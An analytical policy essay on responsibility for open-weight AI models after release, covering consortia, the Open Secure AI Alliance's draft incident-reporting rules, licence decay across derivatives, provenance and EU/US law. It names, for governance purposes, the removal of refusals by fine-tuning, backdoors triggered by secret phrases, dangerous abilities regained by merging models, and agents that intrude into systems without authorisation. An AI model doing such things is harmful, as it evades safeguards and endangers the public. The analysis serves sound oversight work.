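BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published the language model BLOOM in July 2022. Hugging Face started the project with two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, and the researchers trained the model on a French public supercomputer. BigScience called itself a research workshop and was not incorporated. BLOOM's licence names the participants in BigScience as the licensor, so someone harmed by BLOOM would have to find a participant who could be sued before arguing about fault. The licence also prohibits a list of harmful uses and disclaims liability. The researchers published a model card that describes BLOOM's limitations, biases and unsuitable uses but contains little about altered versions.

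BigCode, led by two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, followed the same open approach. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, a model for writing software. It also published a governance card explaining how the project worked, and a tool that let programmers check whether their code was in the training data and ask for its removal. Outsiders could therefore learn much about the data and knew which companies to approach. StarCoder's licence disclaims liability, as BLOOM's does.

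Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus model. They released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is part of ETH Zurich. Along with the weights, they published the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check what went into the model. Two permanent universities are also easier to hold to account than a workshop that ends. But they released the model under the Apache licence, which disclaims warranties and most liability, so they have not promised to pay for harm.

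OpenEuroLLM is larger and more formal. It began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague and funded by the EU. The EU's standard grant agreement makes partners jointly responsible to the funder for carrying out the technical work, which gives the funder a remedy if a partner fails to deliver. This joint responsibility is not a safety rule, however, because partners who publish an inadequately tested model on time may still have delivered what they promised.

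In the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026, companies develop open models together. Nvidia already publishes its own models under the Nemotron name, so the public will probably hold it responsible for whatever the coalition releases, even if another member ran the tests. That makes Nvidia the obvious owner of the safety case. But Nvidia also sells the chips the models run on, which is a good reason to give another member or an outside tester the power to stop a release.

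The five arrangements differ mainly in how easy it is to find a responsible organisation, but identifying one does not show whether the model was safe to publish. Anyone who wants to rely on a jointly built model should ask the consortium for the decision to publish, the results of tests on altered copies, and the clause stating who pays if the tests were wrong.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public and an industry letter supporting open weights appeared. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) named 37 members that day, including Microsoft, Cisco, Palantir, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put membership at more than 120 by 4 August. Tech.eu's *Nvidia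 defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in October.

The alliance mostly produces tools for securing AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks. Microsoft contributed software that coordinates several agents to find and demonstrate bugs. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format that stores weights without letting hidden code run. Members also publish models, including one from Mistral that screens text and images for unsafe content.

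A few of these tools could give limited help with a release decision. Nvidia's Garak scans a model for jailbreaks, leaks and similar weaknesses before its developer ships it. It attacks the model through prompts, so it would not show what M can do after someone has retrained it. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, released an evaluation of models derived from open ones and says further training can reduce the risks it found. But anyone with the weights could train the model again and undo the improvement.

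The alliance's governance came later than its tools. At the launch, VKTR, a news site about AI at work, noted that the alliance had not explained how members with competing commercial interests would coordinate. On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which describes itself as a neutral home for rivals who need to cooperate. The move reduced Nvidia's formal control but did not in itself create any duties for members. In *AI security has to be built in the open*, its home page at the time of the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites members to contribute tools, models or research, collaborate on standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. Neither that page nor the launch statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, contains a charter or a condition that members must meet before publishing a model, although the launch statement calls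 for "rigorous evaluation".

The Linux Foundation vets applicants. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval and that some organisations might not be welcome. When the interviewer asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, he pointed to the number of participants and admitted that some would wonder whether sharing was good for their business. The long queue shows that companies want to join, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome obligation, because joining has not yet required one.

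### What SAFE would require

SAFE comes closest to a set of duties. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on it on 4 August. Members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would also report some near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

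| Time limit | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where security, law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

A member could not escape the duty by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation. This matters because many of the year's incidents began in tests that went wrong. SAFE's analysts would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, such as blocking an agent's internet access unless someone has approved the destination.

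SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, under which the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Axios found no comparable formal protection in SAFE for a company that discloses something damaging. SAFE's backers expect the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats to be enough. Nvidia's deputy security chief said in the first week that there had been very little pushback, but no company had yet had to report an embarrassing failure under the scheme.

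SAFE suits hosted systems and companies' own agents much better than open-weight models. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But a criminal who downloads a model can use a harness that keeps no records, and has no duty to report to SAFE. SAFE could still collect reports from victims that are members, but investigators might have evidence only from the victim.

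The reporting duties also start too late to prevent a bad release. If two members of a consortium find before publication that M completes a dangerous task, the duties don't yet apply, because nobody has broken into a system or exposed any data. The draft could treat such a result as a near miss, which would at least warn other developers. The consortium would still need its own rule to stop the release.

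### The alliance's case for open models in defence

The alliance argues, as the July letter does, that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. It adds that defenders should be able to inspect and adapt these models, and that having many to choose from prevents one supplier's failure or refusal from leaving every defender helpless. Nvidia's main example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents.

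The supplier of a closed model could have met the same need by exempting verified investigators from the model's filters. But it would have had to verify each hospital or small firm in advance, and many would have been left out.

The alliance also relies on the history of open-source software, in which many people can inspect a program and repair its flaws. The comparison works well for harnesses, scanners and access controls, which are ordinary software and make up most of what the alliance produces. It works less well for weights, because nobody can read billions of them the way a programmer reads source code, often well enough to see why it fails. Users of faulty software also have a reason to install the repair, while an attacker may prefer the faulty model. The Linux Foundation partly accepts this, writing that no single developer can control released weights and that modified versions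 can be hard to trace.

Nvidia replies that misuse is not unique to open models and that closed ones do not stop determined attackers. Both points are true, but neither shows how much risk a particular release would add. According to The Stack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he did not join because open-weight models could be used as weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. Both companies have a commercial stake in the dispute, so neither's position does much to resolve it.

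The alliance could support open models and still require its members to test them. In its launch statement, it opposes "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems, but requiring members to test altered copies and publish the results would not be a blanket restriction. Excluding members that break the rule might be a real penalty while hundreds of companies are waiting to join. SpaceXAI, a founding member that plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, may be an early case. Neither the launch statement nor the home page requires it to show the other members any test results first.

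## Assigning responsibility after release

Suppose Model M passes its remaining tests and Hanna Virtanen approves its release in June 2027. Within a week, one stranger has compressed M to run on a laptop, another has removed its refusals, and a clinic has trained it to draft letters to patients. If one of these versions contributes to harm, it will matter who could have noticed the problem and who could still have acted on it.

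### Five parties and their powers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to divide up this work. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, drew on a workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub. They list 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and name the parties that should lead or support each one. They assign tasks more than blame, so the last column of this table goes further than they do:

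| Party | What it can know | What it can still do | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and whatever people report or publish later | Warn people, retest, stop official downloads, publish a corrected version | The decision to release, the safety claim and its response to reports |
| Hosting platform | Who uploaded a file, what its page claims and how often people download it | Hide or remove files, suspend accounts, pass on warnings | Acting on credible reports and applying its rules consistently |
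| Modifier | What it changed and why | Test and document its version, repair lost safeguards, withdraw its own copy | The effects of its changes and whether it disclosed them |
| Application builder | Who its users are and what they ask for | Add filters, monitor use, block accounts, switch models | Whether the whole product is safe for its purpose |
| User | What they intend to do with the answers | Check answers, report faults, stop | Deliberate misuse and avoidable carelessness |

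Developers lead, alone or jointly, on 12 of the 15 measures, application builders on six and hosting platforms on five. Modifiers lead on only one, fitting safety measures to their particular use, though they support seven others. That seems too little for the party whose changes can undo everyone else's precautions. Srikumar and colleagues thought modifiers might need closer attention as their part of the industry matured, and the thousands of models on Hugging Face modified to remove refusals suggest they were right.

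A hosting platform that runs M on its own servers can monitor requests much as an application builder can, but one that only offers the file cannot see how M is used after the download. Platforms enforce their rules through user accounts, which Srikumar and colleagues say works better against people who upload models than against people who download them. A platform could check every model before listing it, but this would slow developers who update their work often and might turn the platform from a neutral host into a publisher.

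Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) argues that organisations deploying frontier models are often best placed to detect misuse. This is true of the clinic, which can see what its staff ask M to do, but not of a criminal with a private copy, who is modifier, application builder and user at once. Srikumar and colleagues therefore separate reckless use from deliberate misuse. Good documentation can stop the clinic from using M for diagnosis by mistake, but a poisoner will ignore it.

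The Partnership on AI's later *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also spreads responsibility across the chain. As in a consortium, the parties can leave tests undone unless each one states which file it received, what it changed and what it tested afterwards.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can use a licence to try to restrict what later users and modifiers do with a model. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, allow people to use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses and require modifiers to pass the restrictions on. Meta and Google have released Llama and Gemma models under their own restrictive terms. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a derivative of a RAIL-licensed model breaks the chain of restrictions if its own licence omits them.

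Srikumar and colleagues point out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce these terms, so a person harmed by a forbidden use may have no claim under the licence. The developer may not know about the breach or be able to afford a lawsuit. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on a contract that later recipients never agreed to.

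Strict terms can also push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which could reduce investment in the safest ones. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that RAIL licences help express expectations but cannot govern downstream harm on their own. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats strong enforcement and suitable laws as necessary additions to what developers and platforms can do.

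A licence is still useful because a company with lawyers will probably read it, and a platform can cite it when removing a model. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that platforms list the licences they are prepared to act on, which would give developers a reason to write precise terms.

### How quickly restrictions disappear

Someone who modifies a model may leave its restrictions off the new model's page without meaning any harm. Xu, Ye and colleagues measured how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). In October 2025 they collected records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program classified the licences,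 and its answers matched checked labels on about 95% of a sample of 200.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would still show one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was enough to determine which terms applied to a model. This is a stricter test, because a gap on an ancestor's page can leave a descendant's terms unclear. Only 38% of models passed after one step. The share sometimes rose above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80% of descendants lack sufficient evidence. Most derivatives are only a few steps from the original, and the record is already insufficient for many of them, so the name may make the problem sound more distant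 than it is.

Merging models adds another difficulty because the parent models may have conflicting licence terms. Among merged models with restrictions on only some of their parents, 6.6% appeared under a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those with restrictions on all their parents. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

Ordinary software does better. In Python packages used for comparison, average licence strictness fell by more than half over two steps and then roughly levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute this to packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable form. The comparison is loose because using a package is different from altering it and the two measures differ.

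Platforms could require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models with missing terms inherit those of their ancestors, and found that it did not move the horizon until platforms enforced it in more than half of cases. Many families of models have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, moved the horizon to almost 20 steps on average at 75% enforcement. A default gives readers a definite answer but does not show what the original developer wanted.

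Restrictions are lost even more often when a model becomes part of an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that AI-specific licences were kept in only 4.2% of such transitions. Neither study measured whether people obeyed the restrictions, and Xu and colleagues stress that a term missing from a web page may still be legally binding. But the results show that M's developer cannot expect the clinic to learn about a restriction from the page of the derivative it downloaded.

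### Knowing which model you have

If the clinic downloads M directly, it can compare the file's hash with the one in the audit report. A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The developer signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) recommends signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users.

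A signature does not show that a model is safe, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign any file. The signature also stops matching once someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, so the person who compressed M would have to sign the new file and state which version of M it came from. The clinic could then check both signatures but would still have to trust that person's account of the changes.

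When a modifier gives no account, researchers can sometimes infer which models a model descends from by comparing its weights with those of known models. This might show that a file comes from M, but not what someone added to it. Developers can also plant a fingerprint in the weights, such as a known reply to a secret phrase. Tse and colleagues think such methods make anonymous misuse harder, but note that people can defeat them with some effort.

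Watermarks in a model's output help people trace a text or image back to an AI system. A company that hosts a model can add them to everything it produces. Someone running M at home can leave out the software that adds them, and further training can weaken marks that the developer built into the weights. So although a watermark is useful evidence that an AI system produced something, people can infer almost nothing from its absence.

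### What Microsoft and Nvidia advise

Companies that run open models have to make these checks themselves. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia in October 2026 on how to do so. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

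The guidance tells companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Two different files can give the same answers to every question a tester asks, even if one contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a specific sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. Two groups of security researchers have recently demonstrated backdoors in open-weight models. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains make such attacks more likely to succeed, since any one contributor can introduce the harmful behaviour.

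Signing would protect the clinic from a backdoor that someone added after the developer signed the file, but not from one that the developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, had already put there. Microsoft has also built a scanner to find backdoored models at scale, according to its *AI and agents* page, but a clean scan can only rule out backdoors that the scanner can detect.

Many models have no signature, and the guidance advises companies to record this as an open risk. That is reasonable as long as someone then decides whether the risk is acceptable. After deployment, companies should watch for new variants, changes to the sites that distribute the model, and newly discovered weaknesses. They should also keep filters, access limits and human oversight that they can update faster than anyone could retrain the model.

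This is sound advice for a bank with a security department, but a small clinic could do little of it alone. Both companies benefit when customers run open models, so they have some interest in treating safety as the customer's job. They have since offered more help through Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that Nvidia launched on 1 December with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026). It combines tests with further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. Artificial Analysis uses the companies' list of risks in a public index that tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

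### A plan for Model M after release

M's developer should write its own plan before publishing the weights, with a named person in charge and enough money to keep it going if the company moves on to other models. The plan needs five parts:

- A secure reporting channel is open to outsiders and staff, and somebody reads it every day. Srikumar and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and sharing anonymised reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases.
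- A weekly search of hosting sites looks for derivatives of M, starting with popular ones, merged ones and any that advertise biology skills or missing refusals.
- Certain events trigger new tests within a set number of days. They include the release of a stronger public biology model, a cheaper way to restore filtered knowledge, and a credible report that a derivative can do one of the five tasks in M's safety claim.
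- Each major host has a named contact who can receive a file's hash, the reason for concern and a specific request, without instructions for repeating the alteration.
- A corrected version gets a new number, hash and signature, with a note on what changed and who needs to install it.

The search will miss private copies. Tse and colleagues suggest also looking for indirect signs, such as new kinds of abuse on similar hosted models, because people may be doing the same things with downloaded ones.

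Fully testing every derivative would be expensive. The restricted models in the study by Xu and colleagues had an average of about 70 descendants each. With 90 runs on each of five tasks, M's developer would need 31,500 runs to test that many. It could start with ten runs per task, which would catch a derivative that usually succeeds, and run the full test only on suspicious cases.

### One incident, hour by hour

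Now suppose someone merges M with a biology model that came out after M's release. The merged model has been online for six days when the first report arrives. All the details are invented:

| Time after the report | What people do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | A virologist reports that the merged model can do one of the five tasks. The duty manager logs the report and replies. | People have downloaded the file 2,300 times. |
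| 1 hour | An engineer saves a copy on an isolated machine and records its hash. The model's page has a permissive licence and does not mention M. | |
| 3 hours | A comparison of the weights indicates that the file comes from M and the new biology model. | Both parent models are public. |
| 4 hours | The duty manager sends the hash to every major host and asks them to suspend downloads during testing. | |
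| 7 hours | The main host hides the page and finds four exact copies. | A compressed copy with a different hash is still spreading elsewhere. |
| 12 hours | The merged model completes the task in 6 of 20 runs. M and the biology model each fail all 20 when tested alone. | |
| 14 hours | Virtanen withdraws the safety claim, stops official downloads of M and informs a government AI institute. | Existing copies of M still work, and anyone can merge them again. |
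| 24 hours | The developer tells application builders that unaltered copies of M have not changed, and asks modifiers not to merge M with biology models. | The notice tells attackers which kind of alteration to try. |
| 72 hours | Hosts have removed nine of the 11 known copies. Two sites have not replied. | |
| 30 days | The developer publishes version 1.1, trained without some of the laboratory material that helped the merged model. | Anyone who wants the dangerous ability can keep using version 1.0. |

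The developer asked the hosts to act before it knew whether the report was true. This makes sense when the action can be reversed and the harm being investigated cannot. If the report was false, a modifier would have lost about a day of downloads, and the host could then have restored the page. The file was gaining about 16 downloads an hour, so waiting for the test result would have allowed roughly 130 more.

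Testing the two parent models separately also mattered, because if the biology model had completed the task alone, M would have added little and withdrawing it would have done less good. The 24-hour notice was a harder choice. Without it, the clinic might have shut down a safe service because of a rumour, but publishing it revealed some information. The developer could warn hosts and large users privately first, as long as it told everyone else soon after.

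Version 1.1 will mostly help people who have not started building yet, because they will build from the safer file. The weekly search might have helped more. It should have found a merged biology model within six days, but the developer searched only for M's name, which the model's page did not mention.

### Who answers for an altered model

On one view, whoever alters a model becomes responsible for it. The modifier chose the change, knows what it was and had the best chance to test the result before sharing it. Developers might never release weights if they were responsible for everything strangers did with them. EU guidance reflects a limited version of this view, treating a modifier as the provider of a model it has changed significantly.

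The opposing view is that a developer should be held responsible for modifications it could have foreseen. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting access to open models but proposes that their commercial distributors bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

The first view works badly when the alteration is easy and common. M's developer knows before release that somebody will remove the refusals, and can easily find out what the resulting model would do. If that version could guide a poisoner, the developer should answer for having published M anyway, as should the stranger who removed the refusals for sharing the result.

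The second view works badly when someone spends $20 million teaching M an ability that no reasonable test would have revealed. Almost any harm is foreseeable in a general way, so the developer needs some limit to what it must consider. The adversary's budget, skills and time, as specified in the safety claim, can set that limit. A developer could abuse this by choosing a weak adversary, so an auditor or regulator should judge whether the choice was realistic.

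The clinic's case falls between these two. Training on harmless letters can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The developer should have warned about this, and the clinic should have tested its version before patients depended on it. If neither did, the clinic's failure does not excuse the developer's.

The merged model is the hardest case. The developer had tested M with the strongest biology model available before release, but it could have expected a better one to appear. It should be held responsible for how much margin its tests left for stronger models and for failing to notice the derivative for six days. The person who merged the models should be held responsible for publishing the result untested and without naming M. If that person is anonymous or unable to pay, anyone harmed could seek compensation only from the developer or the host. That possibility may be a good reason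 to require developers to carry insurance, but it does not show that the developer was at fault.

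## Meeting legal duties and public policy

The stranger who merged Model M with a biology model may not have broken any AI law. Most of the rules now in force depend on how much computing power went into a model, how much money its developer makes, or whether someone supplied the model as part of a business, and few depend on what an altered copy can do. A developer can therefore meet all its legal duties and still lack the evidence for its safety claim.

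To see how the law applies, suppose a Finnish company trained M, which has 100 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ for M.

### What open-source models escape in the EU

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53 the provider, normally the organisation that developed the model and put it on the EU market, has four duties:

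- Keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, and show this to regulators who ask.
- Give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can inspect published weights. But people cannot tell from the weights how the developer tested the model, and this article does not require an exempt developer to keep a record of that testing, which is the record someone judging an open release would most want to see.

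Many open-weight models do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and cannot charge for access. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or that require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Alibaba's limits on commercial use of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model would probably disqualify it, while the smaller version under the Apache licence meets the licence condition. The guidelines allow narrow safety terms, so a developer can forbid clearly dangerous uses without necessarily losing the exemption.

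### When the duties return

M's developer gets no exemption, however permissive M's licence is. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and M's took almost twice that. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, though it may argue that the model is unusually harmless for its size.

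All four ordinary duties then apply. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, a provider decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The provider sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident is two to 15 days,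 depending on the harm. OpenAI and Mistral, which both publish some open weights, signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Code asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider plans to distribute the model. This is especially important for open release. A developer that tested only M's trained refusals would struggle to meet this standard. The tests on altered copies in M's decision record address it directly. The provider still chooses how much risk to accept.

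The Code treats the security of weights differently. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from METR, limits the duty to protect unreleased weights to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. Protecting a model's weights has little benefit when thieves can download a better model. Each stronger open release can therefore relieve the developers of weaker closed models of this duty.

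The Commission could not enforce any of these rules at first. Its powers to request information, access models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

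Because a recall would not reach private copies of M, the Commission's powers would be most useful before the weights are published. But the Act does not require a provider to get approval first, so M's developer could notify the Commission, send its report and release the weights on the same day.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model counts as a new provider if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For M, that threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The clinic that trained M on its letters might have used 50 million tokens, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 200,000 times less than the threshold. Removing M's refusals can take even less, and merging two models takes almost no training.

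By contrast, a company that trained M on 11 trillion tokens of Swedish newspapers would become a provider, even if this made M no more dangerous. Because M is above the systemic-risk threshold, the company would also take on the heavier duties. A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model only has to document its own changes.

This rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. But it measures effort, and the alterations that most undermine a safety claim often take little effort. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold. The AI Act therefore leaves the original developer as the only provider for most altered copies, but does not make it responsible for everything that others do to the model.

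Under the guidelines, when several organisations jointly have a model developed, the coordinator usually counts as the provider, though the consortium may instead. If the members have not chosen who owns the safety case, that responsibility could in effect fall to whichever of the two is legally the provider.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively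 difficult. The directive covers death, injury, harm to private property and the destruction of personal files.

A manufacturer cannot escape this liability through a contract or licence. The disclaimers in the Apache licence, which Apertus uses, would not defeat an injured patient's claim if the Directive applied.

The Directive often won't apply, because it excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for free would normally be exempt. If a company builds that model into a paid product, the company is liable for defects in both the model and its own work, and an injured person cannot claim against the university under the Directive.

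A company that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model is harder to classify. Supplying software for a price, or in exchange for personal data, is commercial, but courts may disagree about whether supplying a free file that advertises a paid service is too. They may also have to decide whether a file of weights on its own counts as software, since the Directive does not cover mere information. M's developer would be unwise to rely on winning either argument.

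Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where no product-safety rule sets a threshold for what counts as substantial, one condition is that the original manufacturer had not foreseen the change in its initial risk assessment. M's developer foresaw that people would remove the refusals and tested a version without them, so a court might hold that removing them was not a substantial modification. A careless developer would then have a better argument for shifting responsibility than a careful one, though a court could still avoid that result by finding that the careful developer's product was not defective.

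None of this helps the victim of a poisoner who used M very much. The poisoner's deliberate act makes it hard to show that a defect caused the injury, and the Directive probably doesn't cover the stranger who posted the altered copy for free.

### From monitoring to voluntary testing in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and prepare to act if they grew.

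*To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article in Mint by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, summarises NTIA's advice as a finding that the marginal risks of open models do not justify restrictions, but this leaves out half of the advice. NTIA was judging the models of 2024, and an agency that followed its recommendation would now have to consider results such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

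President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit advanced models for government review before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

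Public information about how the White House's AI vetting framework would treat open models comes from unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said the framework would focus on American developers' top products and would not apply to open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, says officials told companies the same about Chinese open models at a meeting on 4 August. The exemption is likely, given that two news organisations reported it, but outsiders cannot check how the framework defines an open model or whether a company could avoid testing simply by promising to publish the weights later.

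The White House has not publicly given its reasons. One possible reason is that open models trail closed ones, so testing the leading closed models shows officials roughly what open models will be able to do some months later. CAISI can also test open models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to delay the release. Results for a closed model also do not show how well the safeguards on another company's open model survive fine-tuning.

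Later steps do not appear to have changed this. On 29 September the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as one page long. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider industry.

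Officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Several of them publish open weights, so their auditors could examine altered copies before a release. The published commitments focus on monitoring models and stopping them from entering other systems unexpectedly. A developer can do this on its own servers but not with downloaded copies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have not signed.

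Existing law may matter more. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can act against misleading claims, so a developer takes a legal risk if it advertises a model as "independently tested" when nobody tested the released file. This gives developers another reason to state their claims narrowly. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

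Congress has been more interested in promoting open models than in testing them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which moved forward in early September, would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the objection has some force, since an exploitable weakness is equally dangerous in a model from either country.

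### Whether state laws reach open models

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers the period to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. The main laws do not exempt open weights, but their size thresholds exclude many developers that publish open-weight models.

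California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Making a model available to a third party, including by publishing its weights, counts as deploying it. A developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report. If the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators had. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

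M's training used less than a fifth of the computing power that would bring it under SB 53, so it faces no duties under that law, although it does face the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. SB 53 also doesn't cover somebody who fine-tunes another company's frontier model, unless they use enough computing power themselves to reach the threshold.

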